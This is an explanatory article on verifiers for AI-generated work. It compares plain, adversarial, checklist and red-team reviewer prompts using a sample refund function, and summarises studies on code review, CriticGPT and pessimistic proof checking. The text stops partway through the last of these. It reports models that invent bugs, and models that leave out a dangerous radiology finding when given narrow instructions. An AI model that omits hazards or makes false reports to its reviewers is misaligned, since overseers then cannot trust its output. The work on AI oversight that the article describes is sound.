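# Adversarial, checklist and red-team verifiers for AI-generated work, and the errors each can find

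## What does a verifier do, and how do the three designs differ?

A verifier is a model or person that examines a finished piece of AI-generated work, called the artifact, and reports errors in it or gives a verdict on it. The artifact might be a function in a computer program, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper or a clinical note. People who review code or papers usually call the verifier a "reviewer". Verifiers are needed because large language models produce work far faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that hand the checking to a second model out of necessity.

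A model needs an instruction to act as a verifier. A plain verifier is asked only whether the work is correct or good, and it serves as the baseline for three more specific designs. An adversarial verifier assumes that the work contains errors and looks for them. A checklist verifier answers each item on an explicit list separately. A red-team verifier looks for ways someone could attack the work or be harmed by it.

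Two of these names have other uses. "Red-teaming" often means attacking a running system, whereas a red-team verifier reads the artifact. "Adversarial" sometimes refers to challenging the findings, which are the errors that a first verifier claims to have found. A verifier that tries to disprove findings is a refuter. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a method for finding software defects, gives this task to some of its reviewers. The critic in *Adversarial Review* (2026) is a refuter for only part of its job, because it is prompted to check whether every flagged issue is a real bug and then whether the first reviewer missed any.

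### A refund function

Most experiments on these designs concern code, so a small program makes a convenient example. Suppose a shop asks a model for a function that pays refunds. The specification has three rules: a refund of more than $500 needs a manager's approval, the system logs every refund, and no refund exceeds the amount paid. The model writes:

```python
def refund(requester, order, amount_cents):
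    if amount_cents <= 0 or amount_cents > order.refundable_cents:
        raise ValueError("amount not refundable")
    if amount_cents >= 50000 and not manager_approved(order, amount_cents):
        raise PermissionError("manager approval needed")
    payments.pay(requester, order, amount_cents)
```

The first test enforces the third rule, since `refundable_cents` holds what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. The second test stops large refunds without approval. The last line sends the money to the requester.

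This function has three faults, each from a different error class. The first is a wrong value. The sign `>=` means "at least", so the function requires a manager's approval at exactly $500, although the specification does not. Deleting the `=` fixes this. The second is an omission, something the work should contain but doesn't, because the function writes no log. The third is that the function never checks that the order belongs to the requester, so a stranger who knows an order number can collect another customer's refund. The specification doesn't forbid this, but it breaks an invariant, a rule that a program must always follow even if nobody wrote it down.

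The function correctly stores money in whole cents, because computers usually store decimal fractions slightly inexactly and small discrepancies can add up. The 500 in the specification therefore appears as 50000 in the code. A suspicious reader might report this as a mismatch, which would be a false alarm, a finding that is not a real error.

### What goes in and what comes out

Every verifier receives the artifact, and the errors it can establish depend on what else it receives. Nobody can tell from the code alone that `>= 50000` is wrong, because another shop might require approval from $500 upwards. A verifier also needs the specification to know that a log is missing. However, a reader who knows how refunds work can object to the missing ownership check without seeing the specification.

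Studies of code review tend to give the reviewer a lot of context. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines the reviewer's input as a pull request (a proposed set of changes, with its title and description) and the codebase that the changes would join. The output is a set of comments, each with a proposed repair. The paper's simplest setup, however, makes a single model call over the changed lines. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critic models received a question and ChatGPT's answer. The human reviewers could also run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per example.

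A verifier with tools can run the refund function with an amount of exactly $500 and see that it requires approval, while a verifier that only reads has to infer this from the code. Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts automatic checkers by what they compare a response with: a stored answer, the result of executing the response, or a language model's judgement. The plain verifier and the three designs all rely on a language model's judgement, even when a tool supplies some of the evidence.

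A verifier may return a verdict, a set of findings, or both. Chen and colleagues had their models return a decision to accept or reject, a confidence from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence behind it. The reviewer in *Adversarial Review* lists its findings and ends with a verdict line that either approves the change or names the top issue.

McAleese and colleagues attached each comment to a quoted passage. One of their examples resembles the refund function. Asked for code that opens files only inside one permitted directory, ChatGPT wrote a check that the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT, the critic they had trained, pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, but it overstated the severity of other issues in the code. Their raters therefore recorded nitpicks and invented bugs separately. Only an invented bug is clearly a false alarm,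 though a programmer with many comments to read may not care much about the difference.

### Counting what a verifier gets right

Suppose a verifier reads 100 functions, 20 of them faulty, and accepts or rejects each one.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound functions | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty functions that the verifier catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound functions that it rejects, 12 of 80, or 15%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are correct, 15 of 27, or 56%.

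Precision depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of faulty work, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If the same verifier checks 1,000 functions of which only 20 are faulty, it still catches 15, but it now rejects 147 sound ones, and its precision falls to 9%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to precision in a codebase where errors are rare.

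The detection rate is just as easy to misread, since a verifier that rejects everything scores 100%. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every case for their task, good and bad. These programs produced over 93% of the false rejections. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. The verifier in the table scores 83%, but one that accepts all 100 functions unread scores 80%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the reverse situation in scientific discovery, where valid solutions are so rare that rejecting every candidate yields high accuracy. A reader needs at least both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi use a measure that amounts to subtracting the second from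 the first, which gives 0.60 for the verifier in the table and zero for one that rejects everything.

The same measures can give quite different results when applied to single findings. Suppose a verifier rejects the refund function and reports two findings, the missing log, which is a real error, and the whole cents, which is not. It has caught one of the three errors and half of its findings are right, but its rejection is correct. If it had reported only the cents, the rejection would still count as correct, even though the reason was wrong. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues checked whether each rejection named the requirement that the work violated, and 98.1% of the correct rejections did.

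Counting findings also requires a list of the real errors, and the list is rarely complete. Some researchers plant errors and others use bugs that were discovered later, but in both cases the artifact may contain other errors that nobody has recorded. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark, labelled one known bug per pull request and computed precision as the hits on that bug divided by all comments. GPT-5.2, in a single pass, scored 3.56%, though a judge model classed 83.63% of its comments as useful. Neither number is precision as defined above, because the first counts correct reports of unlabelled bugs as failures and the second gives credit for advice on style. The second version of the benchmark drops precision. It checks whether at least one comment identifies the known bug, and credits other correct reports as valid suggestions.

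"Positive" and "negative" also have opposite meanings in different papers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive case, so the 12 correct functions that the verifier in the table rejected would be false negatives, and the 5 faulty ones it accepted would be false positives. Gupta and Joshi use the same convention. Chen and colleagues treat a rejection as the positive result, so the same 12 functions would be false positives and the 5 would be false negatives. The meaning of "precision" can vary too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), it is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is 68 of 73, or 93%, for the table, whereas the share of rejections that are right is 56%. The terms above (detection rate, false rejection rate, and precision as a share of rejections or findings) avoid this ambiguity, and the results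 of all these studies can be converted into them.

### Threshold and direction

An instruction can raise the detection rate in two ways, and the two cannot be distinguished by the detection rate alone.

One way is to change the threshold for reporting. A verifier that reads the refund function may identify several possible errors with varying confidence, and it reports only those above a certain level. If an instruction lowers that level, the verifier reports more real errors and more false alarms.

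Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, puts numbers on this. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Let *H* be the detection rate, *F* the false rejection rate, and *z* the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well the verifier distinguishes faulty work from sound work. The criterion (*c*) is its threshold for rejecting work, and a higher value means the verifier needs more evidence to reject. The verifier in the table has a *d′* of about 1.71 and a *c* of about 0.18.

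If the criterion is lowered to −0.5 and sensitivity stays fixed, the verifier catches about 18 of the 20 faulty functions instead of 15. It also rejects about 29 of the 80 sound ones instead of 12, so precision drops from 56% to 38%. Its ability to tell good code from bad has not changed. Three more catches for 17 more false rejections is worthwhile only if a missed fault does nearly six times as much harm as a false rejection. For problems where valid solutions are rare, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* instead proposes keeping false rejections low first, then filtering out as much invalid work as that limit allows.

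Chen and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, using review excerpts as evidence. The experimenters varied only how the excerpts were labelled and how elaborate an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. When the excerpts did not show which restaurant they described, the models rejected 99% of flawed and 39% of sound recommendations that came with no account. With the most elaborate account, they rejected 100% and 60%. Sensitivity changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

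Detection was so close to 100% that the sensitivity estimate depends on a handful of misses and deserves little weight. The rise in false rejections is better supported. The study varied the material the verifier saw and kept the instruction the same, so it shows that a threshold can shift this way, but not that an adversarial prompt causes the shift. Jin and Chen did vary the instruction, and for several models they describe a similar shift towards rejection when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a repair.

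The other way is to change the direction of the search, meaning where the verifier looks and so which suspicions arise. The formulas above assume that each case has a single amount of evidence, which the verifier compares with its threshold. That assumption fails for the missing ownership check. A verifier that never considers who is requesting the refund has no suspicion about ownership to report. Lowering its threshold as far as possible will bring up the complaint about whole cents, and perhaps several worse ones, but not the ownership fault. An instruction to check who may call the function can bring up that fault without changing the threshold.

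*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is about whether models can recognise AI-written text, but it suggests a way to tell a shift of threshold from a change of direction. A shift of threshold acts on all cases alike, so it cannot reverse their order. Applied to errors, this means that a lower threshold should raise the detection of every error class or leave some unchanged. If an instruction makes a verifier better at finding permission faults and worse at finding wrong values, it must have done something other than shift the threshold, and most likely changed the direction. Seeing this requires separate counts for each error class, along with the false rejection rate on sound work.

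Training can also produce both effects. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT had much higher precision than ChatGPT but a lower detection rate, which looks like a higher threshold. The same version had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it had trained on, which is an unintended change of direction.

Real instructions usually affect both the verifier's threshold for reporting an error and where it looks. "Assume that there are errors" plausibly lowers the threshold, and it may also keep the verifier reading after it finds the first error, including parts of the artifact it would otherwise have skimmed. A checklist item directs attention to one place, and strict wording may also make the verifier more likely to answer "no".

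### Four instructions for one function

The four instructions below are illustrations, and nobody has measured their effect on the refund function. The verifier would receive each one with the specification and the code. The plain instruction is close to the shortest prompt in Jin and Chen's study, "Does the code meet the requirement?", which allowed only a yes or no answer.

> Plain: Does this function meet the specification? Answer yes or no.

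> Adversarial: This function contains errors. Find them. For each one, quote the line and give an input that makes the function fail. Do not stop at the first error.

> Checklist: Answer each item separately with yes, no or cannot tell, and quote the line that supports your answer. (1) Does the function require a manager's approval above $500, and only above $500? (2) Does it log every refund? (3) Does it refuse a refund larger than the amount paid?

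> Red-team: You are a dishonest customer with an ordinary account. How could you use this function to take money that is not yours, or to hide what you did? Describe each route step by step.

The plain instruction varies between studies. The reviewer prompt in *Adversarial Review* already asks for bugs, logic errors and missing edge cases, then adds "If the diff looks correct, say so" (a diff is the list of changed lines). The single-pass reviewer in Pereira and colleagues' *CR-Bench* looks for bugs, logic issues and vulnerabilities, while the more elaborate version is explicitly prompted to find bugs that the first pass missed. An improvement over the plain instruction therefore means different things depending on whether that instruction asked a yes-or-no question or already told the reviewer to look for faults.

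The plain instruction doesn't specify what the verifier should check in the refund function. The verifier can answer "yes" after noticing that the code has an approval test and a limit on the amount, or "no" for any reason.

The adversarial instruction gives the verifier a reason to doubt every line. Comparisons and limits are natural places to start, so it is likely to check `>= 50000`, and looking for an input that fails is likely to lead it to try exactly $500. It is also likely to check the use of whole cents, and may report that as an error because it expects to find errors. The missing log is harder to find this way because there is no line of code to doubt.

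The checklist directs the verifier to the log because item 2 covers it, even if nothing in the code raises the question. Item 1 covers the approval rule, but only because its author worded the boundary carefully. If the item were "Does the function require approval for large refunds?", the verifier would truthfully answer yes and miss the fault. No item covers ownership.

The red-team instruction is the one that directs the verifier to check ownership, because a dishonest customer would first ask whose money the function will hand over. The verifier may also mention the missing log, since it helps a thief. If it searches only for attacks, it has no reason to mention the error at $500, which makes the function stricter than necessary and so doesn't help an attacker.

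Whoever writes the checklist could add a fourth item, "Does the function check that the order belongs to the requester?", which would direct the verifier to the same place as the red-team instruction. But someone would have to think of that item first, and nothing in the specification suggests it.

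## Does telling a reviewer what to look for change what it finds?

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) studied this question in people. It compared three ways of inspecting a requirements specification, the document that sets out what a program must do. Forty-eight graduate students in computer science worked in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The students read alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to pool their findings. The first document had 42 known faults and the second had 26, none of them planted by the researchers.

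Every reader received a list of fault types that separated omissions from statements that were wrong, ambiguous or misplaced. Readers using the ad hoc method got nothing else and searched however they liked. Checklist readers also got the same detailed questions as one another, taken from industrial checklists, such as whether all interfaces are clearly defined. Scenario readers each got a procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

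A scenario, unlike a checklist item, includes instructions for finding the answer. For the refund function, a checklist item might be "Does the function log every refund?" A reader following a scenario would list every route through the code that ends in a payment and write down what the code logs on each one.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies, in six teams. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

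| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams did best in every row. Across both documents, students found 51% of the faults with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods combined, and professionals found 38% and 21%. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers. In one passage, Porter and Votta call the ad hoc method statistically superior to checklists among professionals, but that comparison is based on four inspections per method.

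Scenario readers found more of the faults their procedures targeted and were no worse at finding the rest, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. This may be because they could still report anything. They had the full list of fault types and a form for recording any fault they noticed.

A scenario combines a narrow target, a procedure and a division of labour, so the team figures can't show which of these helped. Three people looking for different things will overlap less than three looking for the same things, even if none of them reads any better. The gain on targeted faults suggests that individual reading improved too. Another weakness in the design is that teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, and Porter and Votta concede that these teams may simply have been more able. None of their four measures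 counts false alarms.

### One sentence about security

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a much lighter intervention. They recruited 150 people, most of them professional developers, for an online code review and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new users of a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log if a database query fails, and it scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

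One group received no special instruction. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, which was general for one group and tailored for the other. The general checklist had 22 items, adapted from one published by the software security foundation OWASP. The tailored checklist had seven, all relevant to this code.

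| Group | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Counting both vulnerabilities together, developers without the instruction found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), and the other three groups found 127 of 234 (54%). The share found was about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large increase for a short instruction.

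The developers' explanations help show why it worked. Those in the first group who missed the password in the log most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge. An instruction can redirect attention, but neither an instruction nor a checklist can supply knowledge. One developer with a checklist considered the use of MD5 and judged it a good choice.

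Neither checklist had a statistically significant effect beyond that of the instruction, but the estimates are imprecise. For the tailored checklist and the password in the log, the regression is compatible with anything from 0.4 to 3.4 times the odds of detection. Neither this experiment nor the one on requirements compared a checklist with no guidance at all. The ad hoc readers of the specifications already had a list of fault types, and the comparison group here already knew to look for vulnerabilities. Together, the two results suggest that a checklist adds little for people who already know what kind of fault they are looking for.

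The experiment also couldn't show whether telling developers to look for vulnerabilities would make them overlook ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed other defects from the code as far as they could. Nor could it show whether the instruction increased false alarms, because the researchers scored only whether each developer found the two planted faults.

### Naming the target for a model

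The first evidence on models came from peer review. In a pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found that a model gave more useful answers when asked specific questions than when asked to "write a review". They then wrote 13 short computer science papers, planted one error in each, and asked GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct. It found 7 of the 13 errors, with occasional false alarms. They also tried eight other models, which found none of the errors.

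All three of Liu and Shah's main prompts asked for errors, so only their pilot compared this approach with an ordinary review. With two of the main prompts, GPT-4 received the whole paper and found five and six errors. With the third, it received a few sentences at a time, was asked about each batch, and found seven. A difference of one or two papers out of 13 could easily be chance. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, nevertheless cites Liu and Shah as the reason for asking models directly for errors.

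Three years later, Alharbi (2026) ran a larger test in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planting 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine learning conference. Some edits changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or misdescribed a figure. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each manuscript with two prompts. The natural prompt asked for an ordinary review, while the verification-oriented prompt told the model to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the images.

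| Model and input | Natural prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Overall, the detection rate nearly doubled, from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models still missed 78% of the planted errors, even though the prompt named the comparisons that would expose many of them.

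Detection rates varied by model and error class. With the natural prompt and text only, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a *p*-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught 28%. Pixtral caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends. Alharbi gives this breakdown only for the natural prompt, so it's unclear whether the extra detections with the verification prompt were mostly contradictory numbers, which that prompt singled out, or were spread across all classes. The gap between the models is also somewhat uncertain because Pixtral both proposed the planted errors and judged the reviews, though a human check of 63 judgements agreed with it 92% of the time.

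We can't tell from these results whether the verification prompt changed what the reviewer looked for or just made it flag problems on weaker evidence. A review earned credit only if it identified both where the planted error was and what was wrong, so vague complaints didn't count. But Alharbi used the prompt only on manuscripts that contained errors, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean manuscripts.

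Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, did include sound work. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts, and changed only the words around the code. Some prompts attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others said an earlier check had marked it safe or vulnerable. A third kind changed how the task was framed. In one pair of these, which comes close to the difference between a plain and an adversarial verifier, the models had to either "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines".

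Asking reviewers to look for violations rather than compliance raised the detection rate by 19.6 percentage points on average, and the false rejection rate by 18.3 points. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose detection rate rose 17 points while its false rejection rate rose 23. Most of the average gain in detection came from asking for violations, which raised detection 16 points above a neutral prompt, while asking for compliance lowered it by less than 4.

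In another pair of framing prompts, telling the models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly cut detection by 25 points, while warning them about security breaches left it almost unchanged. The models evidently behaved as though they had already been warned about breaches.

Across all the manipulations, including those about the author and the earlier check, the detection rate and the false-positive rate moved almost one for one. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% on a test set in which half the code was vulnerable, so a rejection was little evidence that the code was vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. In signal detection terms, the wording changed how readily the models rejected code (the criterion) but not how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code (sensitivity). The results by vulnerability class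 fit this reading, because no model found more vulnerabilities of any class under the reassuring framing.

The reasons models gave also support it. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had called vulnerable code safe but changed its verdict when the prompt named the security engineer as the author. Unlike most of the other models, it became more suspicious with that prompt. It named the real flaw in two of the nine cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five.

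Two things limit how far this result extends. The models could barely tell vulnerable from benign code, and a verifier that can't separate the two can only flag more of both or less of both. The output format also capped each explanation at ten words, which the researchers acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning. When asked to look for violations, a verifier with room to work through the code might search for them, whereas these models mainly became more likely to answer "vulnerable".

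### What a narrow task leaves out

Radiologists have long known that after finding one abnormality in an image, a reader becomes less likely to find a second, a failure called satisfaction of search. Eye-tracking studies show that readers often look straight at the abnormality they fail to report. Psychologists now call these errors subsequent search misses and have also found them in laboratory tasks and baggage screening. They attribute the misses partly to the effort of keeping the first target in memory.

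In a related failure called inattentional blindness, people miss things before they have found anything, because their task narrows what they notice. In a well-known experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A verifier could likewise stop after finding one error, or ignore whatever its instruction doesn't mention. To account for the possibility that uninstructed developers had stopped after finding one vulnerability, Braz and colleagues reran their analysis as if everyone who had found one had found both. The security instruction still had a significant effect.

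*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models given a narrow task fail to report dangerous findings outside it. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario with each of three instructions. When told to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned it in any scenario.

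The last result is the least informative, because a model that mentioned anything else would have disobeyed its instructions. Shin answers that an instruction also causes the omission in the human experiments. That reply is fair for the request for a work-up, since the request doesn't forbid anything and a doctor who made it would want to hear about the collapsed lung.

In a smaller test of more capable models, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule, though only nine scenarios yielded usable pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases under either narrow instruction, and in 96% even when the prompt forbade mentioning it. Capability alone doesn't explain these differences. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight their training gives to following instructions and to reporting hazards,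 but outsiders can't check this.

The length of the answer also seems to matter. With a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, answers were longer and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of scenarios, although the OpenAI models still never did. This suggests a limit on what the models report. It doesn't show that they failed to notice the finding, which was described in the text they were given. Errors in code or a proof come without such a description, so these experiments are better evidence about leaving out a known problem than about failing to discover one.

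Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model read each scenario with GPT-4o-mini's narrow report and flagged any critical finding the report had left out. The second model caught every omission. On 24 scenarios with no second danger, it raised three false alerts, but none reported a nonexistent acute finding. Open instructions can produce false findings more often than that. In a test with chest images, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of unaltered images when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, but in none when asked to count ribs. That comparison used only 11 images.

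*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) reports a result that seems to count against the idea that finding one target makes the next harder to find. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 counted between one and four letter Ts scattered among as many as 31 Ls. The effect would have made their counts too low, but GPT-5.5 gave the exact number in 99.3% of 300 images and Claude in 96.7%, with no significant tendency to undercount. GPT-5.5 did use more reasoning on crowded images, sometimes over a thousand tokens (the chunks of text a model produces).

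The two studies are compatible because they test different failures. A request to count the Ts covers every T, whereas the request for a nodule work-up leaves out the collapsed lung. Wick's evidence against satisfaction of search in models is fairly weak. All the targets were alike, while a radiologist's second abnormality may look nothing like the first. No image had more than four targets, a number that people can often take in at a glance. Wick tested no people on these images, so the human undercount in this comparison is a prediction.

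### From people to models

Naming a class of error probably makes models more likely to report errors of that class, as it does with human reviewers. Alharbi's figures show a gain, as those for the Java developers do, although it was smaller and may partly reflect a lower threshold for reporting errors. We shouldn't expect the effect to be the same size in models as in humans, because its size depends on why the reviewer was missing the errors. Many developers could recognise a password in a log and just weren't thinking about security. A model that can't match a number in a paper's abstract to one in a table will gain much less from a reminder to do so.

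The disappointing results with human reviewers are a poor guide to how well checklists work with models. People can skip a checklist, and a few developers in the security experiment said they had ignored theirs or read it after finishing the review. Whoever runs a model can require an answer to every item, in separate calls if necessary. That removes one reason for the disappointing results with people, though an item can still be too vague to help.

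The most reassuring finding, that scenario readers were no worse at finding other faults, carries over least well to models. Several of Shin's models missed nearly everything outside the task. They were making a diagnosis rather than checking someone else's work, but a checklist verifier that stops after answering its items is in a similar position. The readers of the specifications had a form for recording any fault they noticed, and a model may need an equivalent, such as a final request for any other serious problem. Shin tested a separate open-ended pass by a second model, so we don't yet know whether adding one line to the original instruction would work as well.

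## What does a verifier find when it is told to hunt for errors?

Security instructions and checklist items specify the fault to look for, but a verifier given an adversarial instruction is told only that faults exist and has to work out where they might be. A verifier told only to "find the errors" tends to list vague doubts, so designers usually add a procedure that turns each doubt into something another reader can check.

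*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google Research in which some model calls write parts of a long mathematical proof and others, called falsifiers, try to refute them. The prompts tell falsifiers to start with the weakest central claims and forbid them to polish or defend the work. Falsifiers look for counterexamples and boundary cases, steps that don't follow, circular arguments, theorems applied where their conditions fail, and any gap between what the proof shows and what the problem requires. For each serious objection to a proof strategy, a falsifier explains how the argument could fail and, where possible, proposes a test that would settle the matter with little work.

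### Attacking the refund function

To check the refund function, the verifier starts by assuming that the code contains a fault. It picks one claim that the code must satisfy, such as "a refund of $500 or less needs no approval", and looks for a counterexample, an input for which the claim is false. Counterexamples are most likely near limits, so it tries 49,999, 50,000 and 50,001 cents. At 50,000 cents the function requires approval, but the specification doesn't. The verifier records the line, the input, what the function does and what it should do, then moves on to another claim.

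Suppose the next claim is that no refund exceeds the amount paid. For an order with 3,000 refundable cents, the function accepts 3,000 and rejects 3,001, zero and minus one. These results are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. Two requests arriving at the same moment might both pass the function's check before the system records either refund. Whether they can depends on code the verifier hasn't seen, so an honest verifier lists this as an open question. Similarly, under Lin and colleagues' prompts, a test program that crashes counts as missing evidence, and only a valid argument or a reproducible test counts as a refutation.

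Asking for a counterexample also rules out the complaint about whole cents, because the verifier would have to name an amount that the function gets wrong by counting in cents, and no such amount exists.

The procedure suits false claims that a single case can refute, such as a wrong step, a failing boundary case or a contradiction between two passages. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a proof for a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. A verifier can refute this step with the set containing 1 and −2, which satisfies the early result but has numbers of opposite sign.

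To find an omission such as the missing log, a verifier has to go through the specification sentence by sentence and check the work against each one, which is close to working through a checklist.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was trained to hunt for errors. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

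Planting bugs helped contractors judge critiques. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The natural bugs were milder and easier for people to spot, since a person had already caught each one.

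McAleese and colleagues attribute the human shortfall mainly to reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs. The main reason makes the result somewhat less impressive, because a critic that makes more claims has more chances to find the planted bug. The models also invented far more bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted its comments. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own.

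The researchers could adjust this tradeoff without retraining the model. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, so their search forces it to begin another quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Each passage a critique quotes adds λ to its score, so a larger λ favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0 before this addition, and another quotes five and scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising λ made critiques more comprehensive but also increased the number of spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for training other models.

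CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating, so about three quarters of its objections didn't lead to a substantial downgrade. Without critiques, a second contractor downgraded "flawless" answers that far only 6% of the time, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

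An early critic did not significantly help contractors pick the working solution from a pair of solutions to a hard programming-contest problem. McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique was too little effort, since finding a working solution to such problems had taken many attempts.

### One reported error rejects the proof

In pessimistic verification, a model checks the same mathematical proof several times and rejects it if any one check reports an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares three ways of arranging the checks.

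- The simple variant repeats a check of the whole proof, for example 12 times.
- The vertical variant cuts the proof into chunks of a fixed number of lines and runs one check per chunk. Each check receives the whole proof for context but judges only its own chunk.
- The progressive variant checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. A proof that fails at one level goes no further, and with three levels a proof receives at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

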